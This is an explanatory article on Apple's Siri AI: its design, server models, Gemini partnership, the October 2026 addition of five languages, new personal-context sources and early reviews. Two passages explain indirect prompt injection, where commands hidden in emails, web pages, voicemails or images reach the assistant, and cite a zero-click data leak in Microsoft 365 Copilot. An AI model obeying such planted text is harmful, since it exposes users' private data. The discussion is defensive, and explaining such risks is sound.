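# Siri AI in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish: Apple's 27.2 language expansion

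## What Siri AI is and how it reached English speakers first

Siri AI is Apple's rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant that has come with iPhones since 2011. Apple released it as an English-only beta on 14 September 2026 and added five more languages on 26 October. It works only on fairly recent models of the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset. It is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems, but their language lists differ. In June 2026 Apple Intelligence supported sixteen languages, including German and Vietnamese, while Siri AI supported only English. In the press release that introduced Siri AI, Apple (2026) promised it to people with a supported device set to English and said that more languages would follow quickly.

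### How it differs from the older Siri

For most of its life, Siri was mainly useful for short commands. Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch writes that for years he used it for little beyond timers and alarms, but now gives it complex requests. His review appears in Michael Tsai's *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (2026), a collection of early reviews.

The biggest change is personal context, Apple's term for Siri AI's ability to draw on the user's own messages, emails, photos and other data. Apple's examples are modest, such as finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email. On stage in June, Mike Rockwell, a vice president of engineering at Apple, asked for "Jeff's new place". He had no address book entry for it, only an earlier message from Jeff. According to iDrop News' *Meet Siri AI*, Siri found the address in that message, then gave directions to a concert venue with a stop at Jeff's on the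 way.

Siri AI also has onscreen awareness, meaning it can answer questions about what is on the screen or act on it. Apple's launch text, much of which MacDailyNews' *Apple's Siri AI, a profoundly more capable and personal assistant* (2026) reproduces, gives the example of a sports fan who is looking at a team's website and asks Siri to add every upcoming home game to the calendar.

Actions inside apps are less new. The older Siri could already send a WhatsApp message or start an audiobook in Audible, and Apple speaks only of "even more" such actions. Siri AI can draft an email from scratch, or edit a set of photos and share them. Some actions in third-party apps were not available at launch, when Apple said that drafting in Microsoft Outlook and searching notes in Notability would arrive "soon".

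For general questions, Siri AI searches the web and writes an answer, and the user can ask follow-up questions as in a chatbot. A separate Siri app lists past conversations and syncs them between the user's devices through iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, said the app exists because people want to return to their conversations and an app on the home screen is the natural place to look for them, Tom's Guide reported.

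### The path of one request

In an example from Apple's launch text, a user asks Siri what a relative wanted to do during an upcoming visit. Siri searches the user's messages and finds that the relative mentioned baking a family recipe together. It pulls up the instructions from an email the relative sent earlier, then adds the ingredients to the grocery list in Reminders, Apple's to-do app. The launch text describes only the result. TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that's profoundly more capable'* (2026) gives the fullest account of how it works, based on a briefing that Apple executives held hours after the June announcement.

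First, speech recognition turns the spoken question into text. The text goes to the system orchestrator, Apple software that sits between the user's request and the AI models. The orchestrator builds a prompt, the full text a model will receive, and decides whether a model on the device can handle it or it should go to a larger one on a server.

A model can't answer a question about an aunt's plans without access to her messages, so the orchestrator looks for them in the index of Spotlight, Apple's built-in search tool, which catalogues what is on the device. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes this as a "semantic index", which matches by meaning as well as by exact words, so a question about an "activity" can lead to a message about baking. Content from other companies' apps is included only if their developers add it. According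 to a question on Apple's developer forum, *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas*, developers do this by describing their content in a standard format, and Siri can then find it.

To make the grocery list, Siri has to take an action as well as find information. The App Toolbox seems to handle this. Apple explains little about the toolbox, but Scientific American lists "tools that carry out actions inside apps" among the things the orchestrator coordinates, and adding items to a Reminders list would be one such action. A model processes the aunt's message, determines that it should look for a recipe next, and finally calls the Reminders action. None of these accounts traces the recipe request itself, so the exact order of searches and model calls, and which model does the work, remain guesses.

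Apple states that the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox "work entirely on device". The index of messages stays on the phone, but if the orchestrator picks a server model, the phone must send the lines that model needs along with the question. Apple's promise that its servers do not store personal data while handling a request would be pointless if they never received any.

Most requests probably go to a server. In his Ars Technica review of the new Mac software, Andrew Cunningham found that most Siri queries failed with the internet connection off, and concluded that the local models "can't do much here". This is a rough test, because questions that need the web would fail offline anyway. Still, it is safer to assume that an ordinary request leaves the device.

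### The models on the device and on servers

Siri AI uses the third generation of Apple's models, called Apple Foundation Models. Apple describes five models in a research post. Where it gives a model's size, it uses the number of parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training.

| Model | Where it runs | Size and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters; the basic on-device model |
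| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the device, for Apple's more powerful hardware | 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time; expressive voices and more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | The everyday server model |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Servers with NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that require the model to use tools |

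AFM 3 Core Advanced is unusual because it runs on a phone, although a model with 20 billion parameters would normally be too large. Language models usually keep all their parameters in working memory, which is fast but limited. Apple instead stores the full model in flash storage, where a phone also keeps photos and apps, and loads only part of it into memory. Other models divide their parameters into groups called experts and switch between them for every token, or word fragment. Flash storage is too slow for such frequent switching, so Apple's model selects experts based on the whole prompt and loads them alongside a large block of shared parameters that it always uses. It repeats this selection only occasionally while generating the answer.

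Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 percent of general text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7 percent. The gap was narrower for the small on-device model, which they preferred on 45.6 percent of prompts, against 23.3 percent for its predecessor. Apple's post reporting these results included no comparison with a rival's models. The graders judged text answers, so the results don't directly measure whether Siri can find the right email.

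### Private Cloud Compute

The servers that handle these requests are part of Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024. The system is meant to let a phone use a more powerful computer without the phone's owner having to trust the people who run it. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements. "Stateless computation" means that a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards. "Enforceable guarantees" means that the technology itself must enforce the rules, because company policy is not enough. "No privileged runtime access" means that Apple's own staff get no special access to a running server, and "non-targetability" means that an attacker should be unable to single out one person's requests. The fifth, "verifiable transparency", lets outside researchers check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

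Until this year, all of this ran on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. AFM 3 Cloud Pro needs NVIDIA's graphics processors, so Apple extended the system to Google Cloud, its first use of another company's data centres for this purpose. Apple keeps control of the software there and says its devices will trust only server software it has cryptographically approved. It also keeps a permanent ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the system to guard against tampered machines. InfoQ (2026) called the arrangement an expansion rather than a migration, since Apple's own servers remain in use, and noted that the companies had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions take part or how much capacity Apple has reserved.

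The June announcements are not entirely consistent about how far outsiders could check this. In the press release, Apple wrote that outside experts could "continue to verify this privacy promise at any time". Its security engineers wrote more cautiously that the Google Cloud part would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer, with an updated security guide to come later in the year. Scientific American reasonably concluded that, until outsiders could inspect the Google part too, users largely had to take Apple's word for its security.

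Even a perfectly private server would not stop indirect prompt injection, an attack in which a stranger hides a command in an email or web page and hopes the assistant obeys it. The attack is possible because Siri AI reads text that strangers wrote, and the model receives it in the same stream as the user's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an assistant that can see private data, takes in untrusted text and can send information out. Siri AI does all three. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security showed that the attack works on a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, where one planted email could make the assistant leak data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. When Scientific American set out this argument in June, no independent researcher had yet tested Siri AI in ordinary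 use, so the concern was based on its design, not on any observed failure.

### What Google's Gemini contributes

Gemini is Google's family of large AI models. On 12 January 2026, Google and Apple jointly announced a multi-year collaboration under which Apple's new models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). The companies said these models would help power "a more personalized Siri coming this year", and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

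By June, Apple's wording had changed slightly. Its security engineers wrote that Apple had worked with Google "to leverage the technologies behind its Gemini family of models", and its research post describes the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". NVIDIA uses nearly the same language and credits both companies with building them. The January wording suggests that Apple started from models Google had already trained. "Technologies behind" could mean that, or just training methods and software. Neither phrase shows how much of a trained Gemini model, if any, is in Apple's models.

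The companies are clearer about which parts of Siri AI Google helped build. At the June briefing, Federighi showed a diagram that marked all of the models as joint work and most of the components on top of them as Apple's alone. "This is the amount of the Google assistant we use, which is none," he said, as TechRadar reported. A request to Siri AI therefore does not go to the Gemini chatbot, but it may well go to a Google building, because AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs there on what Google Cloud (2026) describes as a serving platform that the two companies built together.

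Neither company has confirmed several widely repeated details. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) notes that the companies did not disclose terms, and that the figure of about $1 billion a year comes from its own earlier reporting on what Apple planned to pay. The claim that the largest of Apple's models derives from a special version of Gemini with about 1.2 trillion parameters, which Scientific American repeats, also comes from Bloomberg. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes all of the new models as "distilled from unspecified Google Gemini models". Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, would fit both companies' wording, but Apple does not use the term in its research post or its security post.

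### From the 2024 promise to the English beta

Apple first showed a Siri of this kind in June 2024, when it introduced Apple Intelligence at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC). English speakers then waited twenty-seven months for the new Siri. In the meantime, Apple released Apple Intelligence and sold millions of devices that could run it.

Rockwell partly explained the delay at the June 2026 briefing. In 2025 Apple had a working first version, built as an addition to the original Siri. "We didn't feel it was really delivering on the vision," Rockwell said. Apple chose a second design, which required much more extensive changes, and rebuilt Siri from the ground up. TechRadar could not establish whether this was also when Apple decided it needed Google's help. The delay also led to a class-action lawsuit, which alleged that Apple had misled consumers about Apple Intelligence features.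 eWeek's *WWDC26* (2026) reports that Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle it.

Apple announced the assistant again on 8 June 2026, now under the name Siri AI. Bonifacic (2026), in *Apple reintroduces the AI-powered Siri it announced at WWDC 2024*, treated it as a relaunch of the same product. Apple seems to have expected some distrust. The technology writer David Pogue, in *Today, Apple Fixed Siri*, noticed that the presentation used a split screen to show real software on a phone in the presenter's hand, and that Apple had left in the long pauses while Siri worked. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) granted that Apple was finally delivering on its promise, but pointed out that its rivals had meanwhile moved on to agents, AI systems that carry out longer tasks such as writing code.

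Developers could test Siri AI from that same day, and Apple released it to the public on 14 September with that year's new operating systems. But Apple withheld it from iPhones and iPads in the European Union and from China altogether. Everyone else had to join a waiting list first, as AppleInsider's *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27* (2026) explained on launch day. Some people had waited up to a week during the summer's testing. MacRumors' *Siri AI Will Have a Waitlist When iOS 27 Launches* (2026) had found in August that Apple would be able to adjust the estimated waits to match demand and its capacity, which suggests that server supply was a concern.

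Apple gave no reason in the June press release for starting with English. Apple reports that its new server model beat the old one by similar margins across all the language groups it tested, including languages such as Hindi and Polish that Apple Intelligence did not yet support, so the quality of the underlying models does not obviously explain the choice. But an assistant also has to understand speech and pick the right action in the right app, which the graders' comparison of written answers did not test. Apple (2026) said in the launch announcement that French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish would follow in October.

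A "beta" is usually unfinished software that a company releases for testing. Here the operating systems were finished but Siri AI, one feature inside them, was not, or at least Apple did not want to call it finished. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) reported a few days before the release that Apple had confirmed the beta label. Apple's June press release used the word without defining it. Apple comes closest to a definition in its research post, which says it will keep improving the models "during the beta period", but that post also dates from June and may refer only to the summer's testing.

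Because Siri AI is labeled a beta, users can opt out of it. Cunningham found that the new Mac software offers this choice, although it has no way to turn off Apple Intelligence as a whole. People who opt out can either do without Siri entirely or go back to the old assistant, which Apple now calls "Siri Classic".

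## The 26 October 2026 release in five new languages

Siri AI gained support for French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October 2026, with the 27.2 updates to Apple's operating systems. Washenko (2026), in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*, reported that Apple updated all its platforms that day. Blake (2026), in *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages*, lists iOS, iPadOS, macOS, watchOS and visionOS as the platforms that run Siri AI. Siri AI remains in beta on all five.

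Apple published the announcement in its newsroom as a "quick read" rather than a press release. Tsai (2026) quotes the main passages in *Siri AI Adds Languages*. Apple named the five languages, promised four more by the end of the year, and noted that Siri AI is still unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the European Union.

### From the promise to the release

At Apple's event on 9 September, Lilian Rincon, the company's vice president of AI product marketing, promised that Siri AI would support the five languages in October, 9to5Mac reported that day. *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* (Bonifacic, 2026) gave the same schedule.

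Apple released the first test version of iOS 27.2 to developers on 16 September, two days after the English launch, with all five new languages included. Christoffel (2026), in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages*, found the timing surprising because there had been no iOS 27.1. Apple must have done much of the language work before the English launch, and it probably used the forty days before the 26 October release mainly for testing and fixes.

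The third test version followed on 6 October. In *iOS 27.2βで検証*, an account of these test versions, the Japanese blogger LUCA (2026) describes asking Siri AI in Japanese to copy a week's weather forecast from an app into a note. On 19 October Apple issued the release candidate, the version a company ships unless a serious fault turns up. The public release came a week later, on 26 October. Japanese reports, such as ケータイ Watch's *アップル、日本語対応の「Siri AI」提供開始* (2026), date it 27 October because of the time difference.

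### How the language settings work

An iPhone's device language controls its menus, and its Siri language controls what Siri listens for and speaks. The first is under General, then Language & Region, and the second is in Siri's settings, according to iDownloadBlog's *Devices, languages, and regions that support Apple Intelligence*. Apple requires both to be set to the same supported language for Apple Intelligence to work. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *iOS 27.2上線*, gives the same condition for Siri AI and adds that the user must turn on Apple Intelligence and meet Apple's conditions on the account's region.

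This is mostly a problem for bilingual people, some of whom had set the two languages differently on purpose. In *Apple Intelligence not available with Siri set to French (France)* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum, a Mac user wanted menus in English for software development but preferred to speak to Siri in French. Apple Intelligence would not work with that combination.

Catalan speakers are worse off, because Apple offers menus in Catalan but Apple Intelligence does not support the language. In *Apple Intelligence language*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one user reported that they had always kept the iPhone in Catalan and Siri in Spanish, which left Apple Intelligence disabled. Switching the phone to Spanish helped only after a restart. When the user switched back to Catalan, Apple Intelligence answered one question in Catalan and then turned off. Both threads predate Siri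 AI, but the requirement is the same, so Spanish support doesn't help someone who wants to keep the phone in Catalan.

Apple warns that after a change of Siri language, even a permitted one, Apple Intelligence may be unavailable until the new language has fully downloaded and matches the device language. Someone who loses Siri AI this way presumably gets the older Siri in the meantime. Apple also keeps its older Writing Tools for people who don't have Siri AI's writing features.

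Users do not have to choose the local language. In *How to change Apple Intelligence language based on Apple ID region?* (2025), someone with an iPhone from Japan and a Malaysian account wanted to use Mandarin. The top-ranked answer said to change both settings and that the language need not match the region. By the same logic, a Korean speaker in Canada should be able to use Siri AI in Korean.

When Siri AI worked only in English, Cult of Mac advised people who wanted it to switch their phone to English and move the keyboard for their own language, which is set separately, to the top of the list. Speakers of the five new languages no longer need this workaround, but speakers of German or Italian still do.

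How Siri handles a sentence that mixes two languages is less clear. Apple supports this in India. Apple's *Use multiple languages to speak to Siri in India* describes how users who set Siri to English (India) can mix languages such as Tamil or Telugu into a request. But any text they want Siri to write, such as a message or a note, must be in English. Users can also choose whether Siri always replies in English or switches between English and Hindi to match the request.

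All of this depends on the English (India) setting, so it gives little reason to expect that Siri set to French will understand a sentence that switches to English partway through. The language model could probably handle the mixture in writing, but speech recognition comes first and is presumably configured for the language the user has set for Siri.

### A French speaker in Montreal

Between 14 September and 26 October, for example, someone in Montreal with an iPhone 16 and both the phone and Siri set to French could use Siri AI only by switching both settings to English. Now she can install iOS 27.2, turn on Apple Intelligence, wait for the download and ask her questions in French. The restriction on iPhones in the EU does not affect her in Canada.

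A user who keeps her phone in English for work but speaks to Siri in French does not meet the requirement that both use the same language, so she has to choose one. If she chooses English, she can still type in French but has to talk to Siri in English. If she chooses French, she loses a few features that Apple offers only in English.

It is unclear whether the release covers her form of French. Apple's software distinguishes French (Canada) from French (France), but Blake noticed that Apple listed only "French", and that even the Canadian version of the announcement had no note about Canada. In June 2025, LennySalame (2025) asked on Apple's support forum, *Why doesn't Apple Intelligence work in French in Canada?* The post concerned one person's MacBook, and mismatched settings could have caused the same problem.

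### Regional forms of French, Portuguese and Spanish

Apple was slow to update its published lists of Siri AI languages. On 18 November, more than three weeks after the release, the Siri AI entry in the Malaysian edition of Apple's *watchOS 27 Feature Availability* still listed only nine regional forms of English. On 21 November, the top of Apple's US product page still said "Siri AI is available in English." By 23 November, another edition of that page had the vaguer "select languages."

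The remaining evidence is indirect. The table shows which regional forms Apple supports for the Apple Watch's menus, for Siri in general on the watch, and for two Apple Intelligence features. The first two columns of regions come from the watchOS list and the last two from Apple's support page.

| Language | Menus on Apple Watch | Siri on Apple Watch | Voicemail summaries | Live Translation in calls |
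|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Canada, France | Belgium, Canada, France, Switzerland | Canada, France | France |
| Portuguese | Brazil, Portugal | Brazil | Brazil | Brazil |
| Spanish | Latin America, Spain, United States | Chile, Mexico, Spain, United States | Mexico, Spain, United States | Spain |

Siri AI probably works in French (Canada), since call translation is the only feature that doesn't support it. The woman in Montreal can most likely leave her phone as it is. If Siri AI doesn't appear, she could try French (France) in both settings.

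Brazilian Portuguese also seems likely to be included, but European Portuguese is harder to judge. 9to5Mac reported that Apple added European Portuguese to Apple Intelligence with iOS 26.1, yet the watchOS list has no entry for Siri in Portugal. Most people in Portugal can't test this on an iPhone because of the EU restriction, so the question matters more to Mac owners there and to people outside the EU who use European Portuguese.

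For Spanish, the two settings don't always have options with the same name. A Mexican user can set the watch's menus to "Spanish (Latin America)" but not to Mexican Spanish, which Siri offers. Apple presumably accepts different regional forms of a language as a match, at least on the watch, because its lists show that Siri AI supports English (Ireland) although the watch has no menus in that form. iDownloadBlog's example of a match is English (US) in both settings, which might suggest that the regional forms must be identical.

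Japanese and Korean raise no such question, since Apple lists only one form of each for the watch's menus.

### Features that are missing in some languages

Some Apple Intelligence features did not gain the new languages when Siri AI did. Blake reported that Apple warned in the announcement that "some features may not be available in all regions or languages". Apple's support and product pages from November are more specific.

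| Feature | What it does | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in Messages and Mail | Offers quick actions based on a conversation, such as adding an event to the calendar | English |
| Personalized Smart Reply in Messages | Suggests replies tailored to the user | English |
| Improved Dictation | Transcribes speech more accurately with a new on-device model | English |
| Enhanced order tracking in Wallet | Follows the user's purchases | English (US and UK) |
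| Workout Buddy | Gives spoken encouragement during exercise | English and Spanish |
| Call Context | Finds relevant information while the user is calling a business | "Select languages" |
| Live Translation in calls | Translates phone and FaceTime conversations | All five new languages, but only one form of French, Portuguese and Spanish |

Call Context, which can, for example, bring up a confirmation code from Mail when the user calls an airline, probably works in all five new languages. Apple's support page marks several other features "English only" but not this one. This is not certain, because the product page refers to "select languages" without naming them.

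Suggestions in Messages and Mail remained English-only, according to both the newer edition of the product page and the US one. Apple also limits Personalized Smart Reply to English in Messages but lists no language limit for it in Mail, so a French speaker may get tailored replies for email but not for text messages.

Apple's pages are inconsistent about two other features. The US page labels the option to adjust Siri's expressiveness and speaking speed as English-only, while the other edition has no such label. The restriction may be out of date, since the US page still described Siri AI as available in English. For Workout Buddy, the support page lists the original version as English-only and an enhanced version, which works without an iPhone nearby, as available in English and Spanish. Apple's watchOS list includes five forms of Spanish for Workout Buddy but does not distinguish between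 the two versions.

Siri AI may also be unavailable in Portuguese on the Vision Pro. Apple included visionOS among the platforms when it announced Siri AI in Portuguese, but its support page lists French, Japanese, Korean and Spanish for Apple Intelligence on the headset, and not Portuguese. The page may be out of date, as other Apple pages were in November.

### Speakers and eligible users

Far fewer people gained Siri AI than speak the five languages. Martin (2026) told French readers in the headline of *iOS 27.2* that Siri AI speaks French, Spanish and Portuguese, "mais pas en Europe" ("but not in Europe"). The restriction applies only in the EU, and does not cover Macs or the Vision Pro. A French speaker in Geneva should be able to use Siri AI on a recent iPhone, while one in Lyon can't but could use it on a Mac.

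In Japan and South Korea, an unsupported device is the more common obstacle. iOS 27.2 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, as 林 notes, but Siri AI needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro. A standard iPhone 15 can therefore run the update but not Siri AI.

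## Changes to what Siri AI can do in the 27.2 updates

English speakers already had Siri AI, so for them the 27.2 updates mainly brought new abilities. Siri AI can now refer back to earlier conversations and search more kinds of personal data. Most iPhone users went straight from the September release to 27.2. *iOS 27.2 now available* (Miller, 2026) explains that Apple made iOS 27.1 only for the iPhone Duo, a new model released in October, and that 27.2 put all iPhones back on the same version.

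### Recall of past conversations

Apple says in its release notes that users can ask Siri about something it told them before, "like the restaurants it recommended last week". MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026) gives a similar example. Users can ask in ordinary words, for instance "What was that Thai place you suggested last week?"

The September version could handle follow-up questions within a conversation, and the Siri app let users reopen old conversations. But Siri could not use an old conversation to answer a question in a new one. *Apple Releases iOS and iPadOS 27.2 with Apple Pencil Support* (Voorhees, 2026) lists this among the limitations of the first beta. Someone who had forgotten the name of a restaurant from an earlier conversation had to find that conversation in the app and read through it.

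Apple is less clear about how much Siri remembers about the user. The restaurant example concerns an answer Siri gave. The introduction to the Mac release notes, reproduced in ソフトアンテナ's *macOS Golden Gate 27.2公開。Siri AIの強化と言語対応拡大が中心の大型アップデート* (2026), refers more broadly to "the ability to retain useful context from previous Siri interactions". That could include things the user told Siri, such as a nut allergy mentioned in a conversation about recipes.

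Apple could have built this by having Siri search the saved conversations whenever a question seems to refer to one, or by having it keep a separate list of facts about the user and consult it in every conversation. The restaurant example fits a search better, but the phrase "useful context" fits either. If Siri uses a search, deleting a conversation would also delete what Siri could recall from it, whereas facts kept in a separate list might remain.

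Whichever design Apple chose, the memory probably isn't stored on the servers that run the larger models, since Apple designed those servers to keep no personal data after answering. If a server model handles the question about the Thai place, the device presumably has to find last week's answer in the stored history and send it with the new question.

Recall works only in English, according to Voorhees, so the woman in Montreal who switched her phone and Siri back to French in October got Siri AI without it. She can still look up an old conversation herself in the Siri app.

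The Japanese edition of Apple's iPhone release notes, which appears in ソフトアンテナ's *iOS 27.2配信開始 Siri AIが日本語を含む新言語に対応* (2026), is consistent with this limit. Apple explains Siri AI from the beginning, including a Siri mode in the camera that can split a restaurant bill or look up nutritional information about a dish. It mentions that users can look back at old conversations in the Siri app, but not that they can ask Siri about them. The site's own summary includes the claim that Siri can remember past conversations, which may come from the English notes. The English notes for the Mac list recall without any language restriction, but it would be odd if the feature worked in Japanese on a Mac and not on an iPhone.

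### How Siri stores conversations

The Siri app syncs conversations through iCloud, so a user can start one on a Mac and continue it on an iPhone, iPad, Apple Watch or Vision Pro, according to the Apple press release quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 adds three new iPhone features I’ve been really loving*. Apple describes the syncing as private. If recall uses this shared history, an English speaker who asked for restaurants on a Mac should be able to ask about them later on a phone.

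Users can pin and search conversations and attach images or files, according to All Things How, which described the app in June, before its public release. In its Mac notes, Apple introduces recall but doesn't explain how long Siri keeps conversations or how users can delete them.

### New sources of personal context

Siri AI could already search messages, emails and photos. With 27.2, it can also search voicemails, photos attached to messages, and the names of people invited to calendar events. Apple also promises "better results" from Safari's browsing history and from Reading List, where users save web pages for later.

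In 27.2, Siri can search voicemails, which it could not do in 27.0. If a garage leaves a voicemail saying that a car will be ready at four o'clock, the owner can ask Siri, "When can I pick up my car?" and get the time without listening to the message. In 27.0, Siri could answer only if the garage had also sent a text or an email. Siri presumably searches a transcript of the recording, so a bad line or a wrongly transcribed number could still produce a wrong answer.

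The other two sources, pictures sent in Messages and the names of people invited to events, also give Siri details that may be missing elsewhere. For example, a friend may text a photo of a concert ticket without typing the date. Siri could already search the user's photo library, but the user may never have saved the photo there. With the names of invitees, Siri should be able to answer "Who was supposed to be at Tuesday's budget meeting?" even if the event's title is just "Budget".

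All of these additions come from Apple's own software, so they help less if someone keeps their information elsewhere. Engadget's *iOS 27 preview* reported that Siri could find delivery updates only in Apple's Mail app, not in the Gmail app the reviewer normally used. Better results from Safari likewise don't help someone who browses in Chrome.

It is hard to tell whether the new sources work in all six languages. Voorhees describes recall alone as English-only, which suggests that they do. The Japanese notes don't list them, but those notes introduce Siri AI to new users and may leave out recent additions.

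The new sources also give strangers more ways to get text to Siri. Anyone who knows a user's phone number can leave a voicemail or send a picture containing text, and either could contain hidden instructions for Siri, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

Users who are worried about this can use a new setting called Excluded Apps to control which apps Siri, Search and suggestions can access. Engadget's reviewer could already block apps in the preview of iOS 27, but 27.2 puts the choices in one place. Because the setting works by app, someone who wants Siri to read text messages but ignore attached photos may have to choose between allowing Messages and excluding it.

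### Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro

Most of the Siri AI changes are the same on the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Apple Watch. Apple's notes and press reports place them on at least these platforms:

| Change in 27.2 | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Recall of past conversations | iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch |
| New sources of personal context | iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch |
| Excluded Apps | iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch |
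| Five new languages | iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch, Vision Pro |
| Faster replies | Apple Watch |
| Write with Siri in Mail's formatting bar | Mac |
| Suggestions in Messages | iPhone, iPad, Mac |
| SynthID watermarks | iPhone, Mac, Vision Pro |

On the Mac, Write with Siri now appears in a new formatting bar when the user composes an email. This shortcut is the only Mac addition to Siri AI that Apple doesn't also list for the watch. Write with Siri itself is older than the shortcut, and it drafts text, edits it or gives feedback on it. In Mail and Messages, it can adapt a draft to the recipient by imitating the wording and punctuation of the user's earlier messages to that person.

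Christoffel (2026) observes in *watchOS 27.2 available now for Apple Watch, here’s what’s new* that the Apple Watch update is largely about Siri AI. The watch gets recall, the new sources and Excluded Apps, but relies on the iPhone for some data. Apple specifies that Safari history and Reading List results come "from your phone", and Christoffel advises installing iOS 27.2 before updating the watch.

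Siri AI also replies faster on the watch, according to *Apple Releases watchOS 27.2 With Siri AI Improvements and Faster Responses* (Levytam, 2026) and *watchOS 27.2 makes Siri AI faster and smarter on Apple Watch* (Chawake, 2026). Apple lists no such improvement in its Mac release notes. Faster servers would help every device, so the cause is more likely the watch's software or its connection to the phone. The gain could matter more on a watch than on a Mac, because people tend to use a watch for quick tasks, such as setting a timer while cooking.

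The Vision Pro changed least. *Bug fixes and performance improvements are all you'll find in visionOS 27.2* (AppleInsider, 2026) describes the update as minor and mostly a consequence of changes to Apple's other systems. The headline slightly overstates this, because *visionOS 27.2 Release Notes* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Apple's notes also cover Siri AI controls, more languages and SynthID. The controls are probably the Excluded Apps setting. Levytam's summary does not mention recall or the new sources of personal context, so it is unclear whether headset users have them.

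### Suggestions in Messages and SynthID

Two other AI features arrived in the same updates. Suggestions in Messages can offer to create a calendar invitation when two people agree to have dinner, without either of them asking Siri. Apple tested the feature publicly over the summer but left it out of the September release, according to Voorhees, who doesn't use it much but finds it handy when in a hurry.

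Apple now supports SynthID, Google's system for watermarking AI-generated images, in Photos and in its image-generation app, Image Playground. SynthID makes small changes to an image that software can detect but people can't see. The watermarks are meant to help people tell whether someone used generative tools to make or alter a picture.

The mark is most useful when present, because a picture without it could be either an ordinary photograph or the output of an AI image generator that doesn't use SynthID.

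### The 27.3 betas and the Siri AI Developer Preview

Apple began testing further changes within about a week of releasing 27.2. On 4 November, Jason Snell wrote in Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving* (2026) that the 27.3 developer test versions had added "some major Siri AI features to Safari".

Snell also pointed to a separate Siri AI Developer Preview, which Federico Viticci of MacStories had analysed in detail. The preview gives Siri more tools, which are functions the model can call to find information or carry out an action. It also updates Siri's architecture, which Apple expects developers to test over a "few months".

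Viticci argued that Apple could not have expanded Siri so soon after the September launch without "a flexible orchestration layer". If Apple can add tools to the orchestrator without redesigning the rest, each new tool should make Siri more useful fairly quickly. Viticci was confident that Apple was building a "Siri Agent" for iOS 28.

The timing is weaker evidence than Viticci suggests, because Apple may have started work on the preview long before September and held it back, as it did with Suggestions in Messages. More tools will also help only if Siri can use them reliably, and Viticci acknowledged that over the previous two months it had often been unclear what would work and what would break when people used Siri inside apps.

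The watchOS 27.3 beta added Siri Recap, which lets the watch listen to a conversation and write a short summary of it. It works only on the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. The system keeps the audio away from apps, Apple and the rest of the watch's software, and discards it after writing the summary. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks of testing that these privacy safeguards limited the feature's usefulness. One likely drawback is that users can't replay the audio to check a name or date that the summary got wrong. The 27.3 update was still in beta when the review appeared on 20 November.

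## What tests show about Siri AI in English and in the new languages

Most people who have tested Siri AI in English say it is far better than the Siri it replaced. They found it good at quick facts and simple tasks in Apple's own apps. It was less reliable when it had to find something old or carry out several steps, and it did much worse than ChatGPT on harder questions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from individual reviewers who tried their own requests on their own phones, so it is a poor guide to how well Siri AI works in French or Korean.

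### The MacStories review

Federico Viticci of MacStories used Siri AI for three months, from the June beta to the September release. He lives in Italy but has access through an American Apple account and a US region setting. He is a demanding tester who does much of his work with AI agents such as OpenAI's Codex. He spent his first weeks trying to replace Codex with Siri AI, which he later called the wrong approach.

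His July column on the beta, MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, describes many of his requests and what came back:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify a ship from a photo | Correct: the *Palinuro*, an Italian Navy training ship |
| Suggest a way from Gaeta to Rome that avoids mountain roads | Good advice: join the motorway at Cassino |
| Create a note in Drafts, another company's app | Worked within seconds |
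| List tasks from two sections of a Reminders list | Found them, but added one from another section |
| List tasks due today | Showed the same tasks twice |
| List overdue tasks | Left some out, apologized, then did it again |
| Get the notes in a particular folder | Returned an empty list |
| Get songs from a playlist | Said it could not |
| Get a link from a note | Said there were no links, though there was one |
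| Put the latest screenshot in a picture frame, using a shortcut | Picked an older screenshot and could not do both steps |
| Find Phoebe Bridgers' latest single | Wrong when typed, right when spoken |
| Find the dates of last summer's break in an old email | Did not find the email |

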